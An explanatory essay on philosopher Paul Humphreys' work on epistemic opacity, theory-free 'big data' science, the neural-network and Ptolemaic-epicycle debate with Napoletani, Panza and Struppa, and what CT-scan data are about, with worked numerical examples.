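# Paul Humphreys on data analysis, big data and theory-free science

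## Humphreys, epistemic opacity and the claim that data can replace theory

Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) was a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia who studied how scientific knowledge changes when computers do much of the work. His best-known idea is epistemic opacity, which means that scientists can rely on a computation's result without being able to follow how it was reached. From about 2011 he also asked whether a science with enough data still needs theories, or people who understand them.

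Humphreys' training suited the subject. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in logic and physics from Sussex (1971), master's degrees in statistics and in philosophy from Stanford (both 1974) and a doctorate in philosophy from Stanford (1976). He joined the University of Virginia in 1978, and by the summer of 1989 he had a National Science Foundation grant to work on the methodology of computer simulation. He co-directed Virginia's Centre for the Study of Data and Knowledge from 2014 and its Human and Machine Intelligence Group from 2017. In Digressions & Impressions' *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a philosopher calls him an unsung hero of the turn towards simulation, and admits to having encountered his work some thirty years earlier and missed its significance.

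Humphreys's *Extending Ourselves* (2004) compares computers with scientific instruments. Just as a telescope extends what people can observe, a computer extends what they can calculate, and so how many of their theories they can apply to real cases. The book already discusses opacity, and Paul Thagard's review of it identifies two sources: a computation may run too fast for anyone to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm may link the inputs to the outputs. Thagard admired the book but thought it undervalued explanation relative to prediction. He pointed out that in psychology and neuroscience, a computer model is mostly useful for showing how some mechanism could produce the phenomenon. Much of the dispute over data and theory is likewise about whether good prediction is enough.

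### The "end of theory" and three ways to read it

The quarrel became famous in June 2008, when the magazine *Wired* published Chris Anderson's essay *The End of Theory* (Anderson 2008). Anderson began with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. He replied that scientists once had to use models, since nothing else could explain the world even imperfectly. Companies like Google, with their enormous stores of data, "don't have to settle for models at all". In his subtitle he claimed that the flood of data makes the scientific method obsolete. By that method he meant framing a testable hypothesis, which is a model in the scientist's mind, and then confirming or falsifying it by experiment.

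Some readers were scathing about Anderson's essay. Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008) called it a new low point for the magazine, and Denim and Tweed's *Wired drinks the Science 2.0 kool-aid* (2008) judged it "mostly bunk" and wondered whether anyone still read Karl Popper, the philosopher of falsification. Anderson combined several claims, so it is harder to tell exactly what these critics were rejecting.

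Theory-free science is the general idea that enough data and computing power make hypotheses, models or explanations of the phenomenon unnecessary. The idea can mean at least three things. Neither Anderson nor Humphreys divides it this way, but the division helps sort three cases that Humphreys discussed, each of which tests one meaning.

Anderson's line about Google suggests that the analysis needs no model of the phenomenon. A forecaster can predict something without any account of what produces it. The mathematicians and philosophers Domenico Napoletani, Marco Panza and Daniele Struppa call this kind of science "agnostic science". Humphreys answered them in 2013 by comparing neural networks with Ptolemy's epicycles.

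Another of his lines, which Denim and Tweed quote, is "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." The idea is that the data carry no theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* describes a picture in which researchers start from the data and generalise without theoretical preconceptions. Philosophers had reasons to doubt this long before anyone spoke of big data. Patrick Suppes argued in 1962 that nobody can say precisely what a model of an experiment's data is without a theory of the experimental procedure, in addition to the theory being tested. Humphreys' own example is the CT scan.

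Newser's *Google's Data Avalanche Trumps Scientific Method* (2008) quotes a question from Anderson's essay: "Who knows why people do what they do?" Anderson did not think science had to wait for an answer. On this reading, theory-free science means that humans don't need to understand the result. Deep neural networks are the test case for this view. Humphreys coined the term "representational opacity" for them, meaning that users cannot tell what a system's internal representations stand for.

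A method can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. A shop can forecast its sales with no account of why people buy, but somebody had to decide what counts as a sale before there were any figures. That forecast is free of theory in the first sense but not in the second. A weather simulation is the opposite of agnostic, since it uses physical theory throughout, yet nobody can follow the calculation from start to finish. So an argument that refutes one version of the claim may not refute another.

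### Two kinds of opacity

Humphreys had cases like the weather simulation in mind when he defined opacity. The definition that later writers quote comes from his *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, published online in 2008 and in print in *Synthese* in 2009. He was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems.

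A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its elements that matter for knowledge. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

Both definitions make opacity relative to a knower, such as a schoolchild, a programmer or human beings in general. Only the first mentions a time, so only the first kind of opacity can appear or disappear over time. The workings of a car engine are opaque to most drivers, but a driver can learn them by taking a course in mechanics. Learning cannot remove essential opacity unless it turns the student into a different kind of knower.

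Humphreys called ordinary opacity the weaker sense and essential opacity the stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), in its 2026 revision, objects to treating essential opacity as merely a stronger version of ordinary opacity. It classes essential opacity as a different kind, because it comes from the knower's nature and so affects every knower with that nature. Both descriptions seem right. Whatever is essentially opaque to someone is also opaque to them at every moment, so essential opacity is logically stronger. But something can be opaque to a person all their life without being essentially opaque, since they may die ignorant of something that a week's reading would have taught them.

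The definitions do not specify exactly which elements "matter for knowledge". Humphreys thought this depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a certain step to be justified in believing the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to count.

### A billion steps

Suppose a program simulates a storm in a billion steps. It repeatedly uses the values of all its variables at one moment to compute their values at the next, as an earlier version of the same encyclopedia entry describes. Even if each step were a single sum and a person could check one sum per second, she would need about ninety-five years to check them all, working eight hours every day.

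If she recruited a thousand checkers, they would get through the billion sums in thirty-five days, but each would know only a thousandth of the process. Humphreys saw a parallel with large scientific collaborations, where no single member understands everything, but he thought opacity in computing had very different sources. He wrote that most simulations are too fast and too complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce in practice. A slightly more realistic version of the example supports his claim. If each step updated a million values across a map of the storm, the same thousand checkers would need about 95,000 years.

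Ordinary opacity can shrink with time. A student who joins the project on Monday knowing neither the equations nor the code may know both well by the end of the year. But she will never grasp every intermediate value and why it is correct. If she ran a second program to check the first, she would be relying on another process that she cannot survey.

Essential opacity is defined by what is *impossible* given the knower's nature, whereas the evidence about speed and complexity shows what people cannot do *in practice*. Someone might object that a person with unlimited time could check everything. Humphreys had little patience with this kind of idealisation. When Frigg and Reiss imagined a computer that calculates every state in no time at all, he called it a "philosophical fantasy". He thought a philosophy of science for actual people should put realistic limits on the knower, much as behavioural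 economists gave up the perfectly rational agent. The storm simulation is essentially opaque if human nature includes a human lifespan and speed of thought; otherwise it is only very hard to check. His argument needs the assumption that human nature includes these limits, which seems sensible for anyone asking what scientists can actually know.

Frigg and Reiss's better objection was that mathematicians might one day find new functions that solve the storm's equations directly, without a billion steps. Humphreys agreed that the opacity between model and application would then disappear. This concession is consistent with essential opacity being permanent, because opacity belongs to a process rather than its result. The new functions would give scientists another way to reach the same forecast, one they could follow, but the old computation would still be impossible to survey.

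The simulation may still be reliable. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán 2024) describes computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. It holds that scientists may believe a reliable simulation's output without knowing the intermediate steps. They can judge its reliability from tests against data, robustness checks, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. John Symons and Jack Horner, however, argue that ordinary statistical methods cannot be trusted to characterise errors in software, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. That leaves testing every path through a program, and a typical scientific program has more than a hundred million paths. The two sides differ partly over what counts as "relevant elements" in Humphreys' loosely worded definition. If a good track record is all that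 matters for knowledge, the billion steps are not relevant elements, and a user who knows the track record faces no opacity. But the steps are relevant if knowing how a program might fail also matters.

### Away from the centre

Humphreys took opacity to show that computational science uses methods that "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Philosophers from Locke and Hume to Quine and Kuhn had assumed that humans do science and possess the knowledge it yields. He repeated the quoted sentence in a 2011 chapter, "Computational Science and Its Effects". Among the sources used here, the fullest account of that chapter is by a critic, Ratti (2026). *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* reconstructs the chapter's argument, then disputes how much control scientists lose.

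On Ratti's reading, Humphreys granted that scientific instruments had long ago begun to displace people from the work of perceiving. But an astronomer at an optical telescope still looks at an image and does the reasoning. Computers take over part of the reasoning too, and Ratti calls the result a divorce, whereas earlier instruments had brought only some distance. The computer becomes a new scientific authority with its own ways of representing things, and people may be unable to follow what it has done.

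The 2008 article helps to explain why this is more than a matter of building a bigger telescope. Philosophers have long worried that people know the world only through human representations, but those representations at least suited human minds. Simulations must also suit the computer, so their designers balance the computer's requirements against those of the people who will use the output. Humphreys called the resulting problem the anthropocentric predicament: how can people understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities? In *Thinking Outside the Brain* (2009), he instead used the phrase for the older worry that humans can know the world only from a human perspective, and predicted that developments in science would make much of that pessimism irrelevant. The two uses are compatible, since machines may extend knowledge beyond the human perspective and still leave people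 with the problem of understanding and evaluating it.

This displacement differs from the one Anderson announced. Anderson wanted to drop the model, whereas the simulations Humphreys was defending run on explicit models but remove the person who works out the consequences. Humphreys also did not think older methods were finished, and he closed the 2008 article by saying that the task was to adapt to a different world and not to abandon successful methods lightly.

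Humphreys distinguished two situations that differ in how far this displacement goes. In the *hybrid scenario*, people and computers share the scientific work, so methods and results must take a form that people can use. In the *automated scenario*, computers do all the work, and nothing has to fit human abilities. He found the automated scenario more interesting philosophically, but expected the hybrid one to hold in the near term and confined his 2008 argument to it. Brandon Boesch's *More-than-human science* illustrates the start of the hybrid period with the American space programme. Mathematicians such as Katherine Johnson did the computations for the first flights, but by the time of the Moon missions, less than a decade later, machines did most of them.

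The distinction between automated and hybrid science matters most for the third meaning of theory-free science. In an automated science, nobody would have to understand a result, because nobody would have to use it. In a hybrid science, someone has to read the output, decide whether to trust it and choose what to do next. That person may not need to follow every step but does need to understand something, and Anderson's essay doesn't address how much.

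## The 2013 commentary on neural networks and Ptolemy's epicycles

Napoletani, Panza and Struppa published *Agnostic Science* online in 2010 and in print in 2011. They argued that modern data analysis rests on the unstated belief that anyone who collects enough data of enough different kinds about a phenomenon can answer most of the relevant questions about it. They called this belief the *microarray paradigm*, after a laboratory device.

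A DNA microarray is a grid of microscopic sites that hold short strands of DNA. Biologists take messenger RNA, the molecules that carry genetic instructions to a cell's protein-making machinery, from a patient's tissue. They label it with a fluorescent substance and put it on the grid, where each site glows according to how much RNA binds to it. In *The Agnostic Structure of Data Science Methods*, Napoletani, Panza and Struppa (2021) describe how an analyst uses these measurements. Each patient is represented by a list X of thousands of brightness values, and the analyst wants a function F such that F(X) = 1 for patients with some disease and F(X) = 0 for the rest. She can look for one without knowing which genes matter or why, by picking a flexible family of functions and adjusting its parameters to make the total squared error as small as she can on patients whose diagnosis is known. She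 then tests the result on patients she had set aside.

One worry is that a big enough data set will contain meaningless patterns, and Calude and Longo proved a version of this in 2017. Napoletani and colleagues reply that the theorem only guarantees such patterns in data sets far larger than real ones, and that it concerns patterns in subsets, whereas F must match the data as a whole. The second reply seems weak. With 5,000 brightness values for each of 100 patients, a simple weighted sum of the values can nearly always match any list of diagnoses, even one made by tossing coins. The analyst's safeguard against such matches is instead the trial on the patients she set aside.

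### Mathematics with no matching structure

In the equation for a pendulum, one symbol stands for the length of the string and another for the strength of gravity, and the relations between the symbols mirror those between the real quantities. Mathematicians call an exact match of structure an isomorphism. According to Napoletani and colleagues, data analysis has no explicit isomorphism between its mathematics and the phenomenon. They thought this was good for mathematics, because analysts could apply some of its most sophisticated ideas without first finding a phenomenon with the same structure.

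They called this practice *forcing*. An analyst forces a technique on the data when she chooses it because it makes further analysis easier, not because of anything she understands about the phenomenon. For example, she might treat a variable that takes only whole-number values as continuous, just so that she can use calculus.

Nardini (2011), in *Saving the Phenomena in Molecular Biology*, gives a case from protein research. An instrument measures the ratio between the amounts of each protein in tumour cells and normal cells. If both kinds of cell made the same amount of each protein, the ratios would cluster around one, so the biologist looks for ratios too far from the rest to be due to chance. The test uses no biology, and a doctor could use it to compare two groups of patients in a drug trial. Napoletani and his co-authors claim only that the analysis needs no model of the phenomenon.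 Nardini adds that they do not deny that biological theory helps to build the experiment and supply the data.

Agnostic science is also different from opacity. Napoletani and colleagues show this with PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages. A page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it, particularly if those pages have few other links. Since every score depends on other scores, the algorithm starts with arbitrary values and recalculates them until they settle. PageRank is opaque in Humphreys' sense because nobody could follow this calculation for the whole Web. But it is not agnostic, since mathematicians can prove that the scores settle on a measure of how central each page is in the network of links, and the designers chose that measure because they assumed that central pages are important.

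### Techniques or models of the mind

Humphreys replied in a three-page commentary, *Data Analysis: Models or Techniques?* (2013). The abstract lists three claims without giving the arguments for them, and it doesn't mention opacity.

Humphreys first claims that Napoletani, Panza and Struppa's approach suggests that neural nets are mathematical techniques rather than models of cognitive processing. Neural networks began as a model of how nerve cells behave, and they have kept the name. The statistician Jan de Leeuw drew a similar contrast in a 1983 talk, *Models of Data*, where he proposed building data analysis around the notion of a technique instead of a model. He argued that analysts with no prior knowledge of a subject must not invent any. There is no sign that Humphreys had this talk in mind.

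The commentary cites only the paper it answers, Humphreys' own 2004 book and a study of typhoons. The typhoon study is *A Neural Network Model for Predicting Typhoon Intensity* (2000), in which Baik and Paek trained a network to predict how the strength of storms in the western North Pacific would change over the next 12 to 72 hours. Their data covered 1983 to 1996. The inputs were climatology (what storms usually do in that place and season), persistence (what this storm has been doing lately) and synoptic conditions (the state of the surrounding atmosphere). They compared the network with a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results.

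With the same inputs, the network's average errors were 7–16% smaller than the regression's. Even a network without synoptic inputs did slightly better than a regression that had them. The network did better than the regression in more years than it did worse, and its advantage seemed to grow as the forecast period got shorter. Changing the number of hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, made little difference.

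This network is clearly not a theory of how minds work, so it suits Humphreys' first claim. But it is less agnostic than it looks, because Baik and Paek based their choice of inputs on the regression model, and they thought they knew the effect of one of those inputs, vertical wind shear (the change in wind with height). In *Relationship between Vertical Wind Shear and Typhoon Intensity Change* (2001), they report that, "as expected", more shear went with higher pressure at the storm's centre, which means a weaker storm. An earlier network, in Baik and Hwang's *Tropical Cyclone Intensity Prediction Using Regression Method and Neural Network* (1998), used only eight climatology and persistence inputs. Later forecasters have added more physics. For example, PreventionWeb describes a network that combines satellite data with the output of numerical weather models.

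Other researchers do use networks as models of cognition. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that networks trained to perform a task can help explain the brain and are not mere curve-fits. They point out that such networks get difficult predictions right, which would be something of a miracle if the networks had captured nothing real. Bowers and colleagues are much more critical and complain of many unjustified claims that networks match human vision, but they too expect deep networks to be important in modelling it. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) examine an inference these arguments often rely on, from a network's humanlike performance to a conclusion about the mind. The inference is risky because two systems can get the same results in different ways, as a pocket calculator and a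 schoolchild do when they add the same numbers.

Humphreys' first claim is right about the typhoon network but too sweeping for neural networks in general. He may not have meant it so broadly, since the abstract only says what his colleagues' approach "suggests".

### Ptolemy's circles

Humphreys' second claim is that the general approach dates back to Ptolemy, the astronomer who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD. The abstract doesn't identify which part of Ptolemy's work he meant, but the reply shows that it was epicycles.

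Planets usually drift in one direction against the stars, but occasionally they stop, move backwards for a while and then resume their usual direction. Ptolemy reproduced this by placing each planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle called the deferent.

An invented planet shows how it works. Let the large circle have a radius of 10 and a period of 12, and let the small one have a radius of 3 and a period of 1. Both start out pointing in the same direction and turn the same way. With angles in degrees, the planet's position at time *t* is:

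x = 10 cos(30*t*) + 3 cos(360*t*)

y = 10 sin(30*t*) + 3 sin(360*t*)

| Time | Direction of the small circle's centre | Direction of the planet, seen from the middle of the large circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 7.5° | 23.5° |
| 0.5 | 15° | 21.2° |
| 0.75 | 22.5° | 5.1° |
| 1 | 30° | 23.2° |

Between times 0.25 and 0.75 the planet moves backwards by 18.4 degrees, although both circles turn steadily forwards. The calculation includes no force or other physical cause. But anyone with a table of sines can do it by hand, so it isn't opaque.

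Suppose an astronomer doesn't know the radius of the small circle but has seen the planet at 23.5 degrees at time 0.25. If she guesses a radius of 2, the formula puts the planet at about 18 degrees, which is too low. A radius of 4 gives about 28 degrees, which is too high. She then tries 3, which fits the observation.

Training a neural network is the same sort of search with far more numbers, sometimes millions. As Napoletani and colleagues explain, a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple non-linear function. One common function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The network then combines the results using more weights, and a deep network repeats this over many layers. The weights may start as random numbers. A procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them slightly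 to reduce the total squared error, until the error stops falling by much. It may stop at a mediocre solution, because each step can only slightly improve the current one.

Humphreys' comparison has some support, because both methods can fit almost anything. Enough epicycles will trace nearly any closed path, and a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. A good fit alone is therefore weak evidence of what produced the data.

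The history fits the comparison less well. In *Otto Neugebauer Raps My Knuckles*, a mathematician recalls suggesting over lunch that Ptolemy's system was an early example of curve fitting. The historian Otto Neugebauer said "No! No! No!", left the table and sent him a two-page letter a few days later. Neugebauer wrote that Ptolemy never used a second epicycle and needed only 14 circles for seven planets, while Copernicus used about 48. When observations showed that the planets moved unevenly, Ptolemy supposed that their motion would look uniform from a point called the equant, instead of adding more circles. The equant is as far from the centre of the large circle as the Earth is, on the opposite side. Kepler revived the equant before replacing it with his own laws.

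Neugebauer also pointed out that describing a Sun-centred system from the Earth produces epicycles. For an outer planet, the small circle reflects the Earth's yearly motion, and the ratio between the radii of the small and large circles gives a reasonable estimate of the planet's distance. So Ptolemy's model shared a structure with the solar system, though it described it from the wrong centre.

If the unit of time in the example is a year, the invented planet takes twelve years to go round the Sun. By Kepler's third law, it must then be about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the small circle's radius would have to be 1.9. The planet in the table therefore can't exist, but the epicycle model doesn't rule it out.

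In *The Role of Formal Methods in the Philosophy of Science* (1979), Patrick Suppes listed Ptolemy with Kepler and Newton among those whose fundamental theory came close to satisfying the needs of their time. Agnostic science is supposed to predict without a physical cause and without any structured picture of the phenomenon. If Suppes and Neugebauer are right, Ptolemy is a good precedent for doing without the cause but a poor one for doing without the picture.

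### The reply

Napoletani, Panza and Struppa replied to Humphreys in *Processes Rather than Descriptions?* (2013). According to its abstract, they explored what follows from seeing neural networks as generic classification tools, which is close to Humphreys' first claim. They disputed his second claim, arguing that the use of models in data analysis is not equivalent to the original use of epicycles to describe planetary motion, because agnostic science depends on the type of problem people pose about a phenomenon and on the processes they use to find answers.

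The abstract doesn't explain the difference any further, but the 2021 paper suggests what it might be. In it, Napoletani and colleagues say that big data methods usually apply to a phenomenon together with a question about it. Ptolemy's model describes a planet's path, so an astronomer can use it to work out where the planet will be in ten years, when it will next turn back or how long it will take to recover. A doctor can use the microarray function only to find out whether a patient has one particular disease, and needs another function for another disease. They add that analysts turn to these methods when nobody can pick out a few variables that would settle the question. Ptolemy didn't have this problem, because his model needs only the time. The difference is real, but it applies less well to the typhoon network, whose inputs Baik and Paek had chosen with the help of a regression.

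By 2021 deep learning had become the authors' main example of forcing. Contrary to Anderson's claim that the numbers speak for themselves, they deny that the data alone explain its success. They attribute much of that success to the mathematics, including the simple non-linear function described above and the rule for when to stop training. On one collection of handwritten digits, error rates fell from 1.6% with a two-layer network to 0.23% with about ten layers, and the general method behind these networks is not specific to handwriting. In *Forcing optimality and Brandt's principle* (2017) they had already proposed a rule for all such methods, named after the mathematician Achi Brandt. Under this rule, an algorithm whose output settles down has either found a solution or needs to be replaced.

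Napoletani and colleagues also try to explain why a method that ignores the phenomenon should give correct answers about it. They first appeal to induction. The analyst finds a rule that fits past cases and extends it to new ones, as all empirical science does. They admit that this is not enough, because the analyst chose her family of functions for mathematical convenience. So they conjecture that these methods, which they call blind, should work best where the variables depend strongly on one another and the relations between them are stable enough to persist across a large data set. They think that biological, social and economic systems are probably like this.

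If they are right, an analyst who uses a blind method still relies on a little theory, because she assumes that her phenomenon has these two features, even if she can't say which variables depend on which. They also say it would be dangerous to base cancer therapy on microarrays alone, because doctors need to look for causes. They see less need for causes in handwriting recognition.

### Templates and interpretation

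Humphreys' third claim is that applied mathematics is more than applying results from pure mathematics. The abstract gives no further detail, but his earlier work suggests what else is involved. In a 1995 article whose abstract is on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he argued that the way a mathematical model is constructed is part of what justifies it, and described three ways of constructing the same model. On this view, two scientists who reached the same equation differently might have quite different reasons to trust it.

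He developed this view in *Computational Models* (2002), which proposed that the sciences are organised around *computational templates*. Otto Lappi's *Computational Templates, Neural Network Dynamics, and Symbolic Logic* (2007) explains that a template is a piece of formal mathematics that scientists in unrelated fields can reuse. It becomes a model only when someone says what the symbols stand for. For instance, the formula for exponential growth describes both bacteria in a dish and money in a savings account.

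A model also has construction assumptions, which are the simplifications made in building it, and a correction set, which is the set of changes its users would try if it failed. Both depend on the subject. If the bacteria grow more slowly than the formula predicts, a biologist may suspect that they are running out of food. A banker whose balance is lower than predicted would look for a different cause.

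The word "technique" in the 2013 commentary can naturally be read as meaning a template. The general design of a neural network is a template, and Lappi treats neural network research this way. One researcher can use the design to forecast typhoons and another to model vision. *Model-Based Theorising in Cognitive Neuroscience* also uses Humphreys' templates to explain how models represent phenomena directly. On this reading, Humphreys' first claim is that the design alone is not a model of cognition, so Cao and Yamins can still make it one by adding an interpretation.

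But the 2002 abstract also says that computational models come with an interpretation "that cannot be removed". In a passage that Lappi quotes, Humphreys warned against picturing a model as a string of symbols with an interpretation added on. The language is "interpreted at the outset", he wrote, and scientists abstract the bare template from it only partway through building the model. By this standard, a trained typhoon network is more than a technique, because its numbers make a forecast only when the inputs stand for things like wind shear and the output for the strength of a storm.

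However, the interpretation doesn't cover every step between a network's input and its output. In a physical simulation of a storm, the intermediate values are pressures, temperatures and winds, like the values at the start and end. In a network, training sets the weights, and nobody has to decide beforehand what any of them stands for.

The possible corrections divide in the same way. Baik and Paek got better forecasts when they gave the network synoptic inputs, and a meteorologist can explain why information about the surrounding atmosphere should help. They could also change the number of hidden layers, but they couldn't work out how many to use from any fact about storms. Brandt's principle doesn't help here either, since an analyst can follow it and replace a failed algorithm without learning what she got wrong about the storm.

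So "technique" fits Humphreys' 2002 view if it means the network's general design, but not if it means the trained network, which is a model whose inputs and outputs have an interpretation but whose middle layers have been assigned none. An interpretation can also change long after someone has built the model. Ptolemy's small circle only came to stand for the Earth's motion some fourteen centuries later, when Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun.

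## CT scans and the theory that data already contain

Baik and Paek's typhoon network took in figures for things like wind shear, and the microarray function took in brightness values. The 2013 exchange was about what analysts do with such figures. The same year, Humphreys also asked what the figures themselves are about. His chapter *What Are Data About?*, the first in Durán and Arnold's *Computer Simulations and the Changing Face of Scientific Experimentation*, begins, "Empiricism is no longer a tenable position in the philosophy of science."

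Empiricists hold that knowledge rests on observation. According to Humphreys, they had trusted observational data so much because it seemed certain, neutral between rival theories, and the only reliable source of facts that could have been otherwise, such as how many moons a planet has. He thought the appeals to certainty and neutrality had lost their force. If he was right about neutrality, Anderson can't rely on the numbers alone, because somebody's theory helped to produce them.

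Humphreys defined a datum as the value of a variable, whether it comes from an experiment, a theory or a computer. He rejected the idea that data are simply given, since they can result from processing and scientists can question them. To find out what data are about, a scientist has to solve what he called the inverse inference problem, which is to infer the source from the data and justify the inference. Astronomers do this when they infer Saturn's rings from the view through a weak telescope. The direct problem is to work out what data a known source would produce.

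### Inside the scanner

Humphreys' main example was the CT scanner, which he called a *causal-computational instrument*. Such an instrument converts input from a physical process into digital form, then computes with it to produce its output. An optical telescope does neither. Adding a digital display to an ordinary instrument doesn't make it causal-computational, because the computation has to help produce the result.

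In a CT scan, X-rays pass through the patient to detectors on the far side. Different tissues weaken the beam by different amounts, as SOCR's *X-ray Imaging and Computed Tomography* explains. Each detector records how much of the beam got through along one line, but not where on that line the dense tissue was. The scanner therefore takes readings from many directions around half a circle, and a computer combines them into an image of a slice through the body.

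Godfrey Hounsfield's prototype solved the equations directly, by matrix inversion. Later designers gave this up because noise in the readings could make the answers unstable and there was too much data. Humphreys concentrated on one of the most common replacements, filtered backprojection.

An imaginary body made of four square cells illustrates the problem (the example is not Humphreys' own). Each unit of density halves the strength of the beam. In grid A, the cells have densities of 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. A ray through the top row is halved three times, so an eighth of its strength reaches the detector. The computer recovers the total density of 3 by taking a logarithm, which here means counting the halvings. In grid B, the densities are 2 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 5 in the bottom row.

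| Reading | Grid A (1, 2; 3, 4) | Grid B (2, 1; 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom row | 7 | 7 |
| Left column | 4 | 4 |
| Right column | 6 | 6 |
| Diagonal from top left | 5 | 7 |
| Diagonal from top right | 5 | 3 |

An analyst with only the row and column readings can't tell the grids apart. She has four readings for four unknowns, but one reading is redundant, since the two row readings must add up to the same total as the two column readings, 10. Her readings fit every grid of the form (1 + *t*, 2 − *t*; 3 − *t*, 4 + *t*), where *t* can be anything from −1 to 2 if densities can't be negative. The diagonal from the top left adds up to 5 + 2*t*, so measuring it determines *t* and therefore the whole grid.

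Backprojection adds up, for each cell, the readings of all the rays that crossed it. In grid A the top left cell gets 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, and the others get 14, 16 and 18. These totals are too high because every ray also crossed a neighbouring cell. Each total equals twice the cell's own density plus the 10 units in the whole body. Subtracting 10 and halving gives the densities 1, 2, 3 and 4. Real scanners need a mathematical filter to correct a similar blur.

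The diagonal readings in the table already include a correction. A diagonal ray travels about 1.41 times as far through each cell as a horizontal one, so the uncorrected reading for grid A would be 7.07. If the analyst forgot to divide by 1.41, she would probably take this for a slightly noisy 7 and choose grid B. She could catch the mistake by adding the reading from the other diagonal, because the total would be about 14, and the same body can't contain 10 units when measured in one direction and 14 in another.

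She also has to assume that the rays travel in straight lines, that the patient lies still and that all the X-rays have the same energy. Real beams mix energies, and tissue absorbs the lower-energy rays more easily, so the rest of the beam gets through better than simple addition predicts. Humphreys pointed out that the bare mathematics idealises the physics in ways like this. One needs to know how the image was made to remove artefacts, which are features that come from the process and not from the patient.

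*High-Definition Tomography*, a description of a European Union research project on CORDIS, notes that CT can give impressive results with many angles and little noise. The project studied prior information about the object, which also helps. If the analyst already knew that the top left cell had a density of 1, she wouldn't need a diagonal reading.

So data and assumptions can partly replace each other, which gives some support to Anderson. The more readings an analyst has, the less she needs to assume about the body. But to use any readings at all, she has to assume something about how densities combine along a ray. Extra readings may cast doubt on that assumption, as the second diagonal did with the forgotten correction, but they can't replace it.

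### What the image is about

Humphreys used photographs to show how processing complicates the question of what data are about. In one example, an algorithm replaces Jack with white pixels in a digital photograph of Jack and Jill. Most people would say that the result is about Jill, although both stood in front of the camera. In another, an algorithm adds a likeness of Jack to a photograph of Jill alone. The resulting picture represents both people, but judged by its causal origin it is only about Jill.

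Humphreys concluded that a material origin alone doesn't determine the content of data, and he wanted any specification of data to include their origin, whether causal or computational. In their introduction, Durán and Arnold summarise his chapter as saying that one must also consider the engineering steps that formed the data. This is sensible advice in a hospital, because a radiologist who doesn't know how the computer produced an image may be unable to tell whether a dark streak in it corresponds to anything in the patient.

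The scan is a good argument against neutral data, but an empiricist doesn't need data to be neutral. *Experience generalized* defends a "small-e empiricism" and follows the philosopher Nora Boyd, who counts the results of technology as empirical if a causal story connects them to their target. A CT image meets that condition. The analyst also couldn't work out from physics whether the diagonal reading would be 5 or 7, so she had to measure it. Humphreys' argument therefore doesn't undermine empiricists' third reason for trusting observation, which is that it supplies facts no theory could.

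He didn't think that theory and data were inseparable either. In the abstract of a July 2011 talk, printed in the *CLMPS 2011 Volume of Abstracts*, he called older arguments for their inseparability "too unrefined" and claimed that scientists can undo the processing, and so separate the theory from the so-called raw data, more easily in simulations than in observation. A CT scan allows some of this, since engineers can calculate from a finished image what the detectors should have recorded and compare it with the actual readings. The title of a later chapter, "Models of Data and Inverse Methods" in *Foundations and Methods from Mathematics to Neuroscience*, suggests that he kept working on the problem.

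Humphreys also used the scanner to argue against Ian Hacking, who had defended belief in what scientists see through microscopes. Optical, fluorescent and polarising microscopes work by different physical processes. Hacking argued in 1983 that if they all show the same structure, nobody can seriously suppose that each has separately produced the same artefact. Humphreys replied that this overlooks deliberate engineering. He pointed to the sinogram, a chart that plots the radiation reaching each detector against the angle of the source. Most people cannot interpret it, so the designers chose a transformation that turns it into a recognisable skull for human eyes. A computer could use the sinogram at least as well.

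This reply is only partly convincing. Choosing a format doesn't create a fracture, and Humphreys himself suggested treating the sinogram and the image as equivalent representations. If a CT scan shows a fracture and a surgeon then finds it, the fracture is surely real. His objection is stronger where designers have adjusted several instruments until their images agree, because the designers then partly produced the agreement. We would have to examine each instrument's history to know whether they did this.

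### Data without a known source

The scanner's designers know how bone affects a detector, and the reconstruction depends on that knowledge. Analysts of big data often have no comparable knowledge of how their data were produced. If a supermarket's records show that a customer bought nappies, she may have a baby or she may be visiting a friend who has one, and no law lets an analyst infer the reason from the receipt. This application of the CT example to big data extends Humphreys' argument and is not his own claim.

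Part of the lesson does apply here. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, cite Humphreys in support of the view that data are made rather than given. They describe a weather station whose log book contains the number 35, meaning 35 millimetres of water in a rain gauge. Wind affects how much rain the gauge catches. A meteorologist with a wind record and an equation for this effect can correct the figure, but without them she doesn't know how far to trust it as a measure of rainfall. Bokulich and Parker conclude that people should judge data by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose.

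Sabina Leonelli puts less weight on where data come from. She holds that research outputs count as data when researchers take them as evidence for a claim, and that data are not straightforward representations of phenomena. This account fits big data, which people often reuse for purposes the original collectors never considered. But someone who reuses the rain gauge figures still needs to know how wind affected them.

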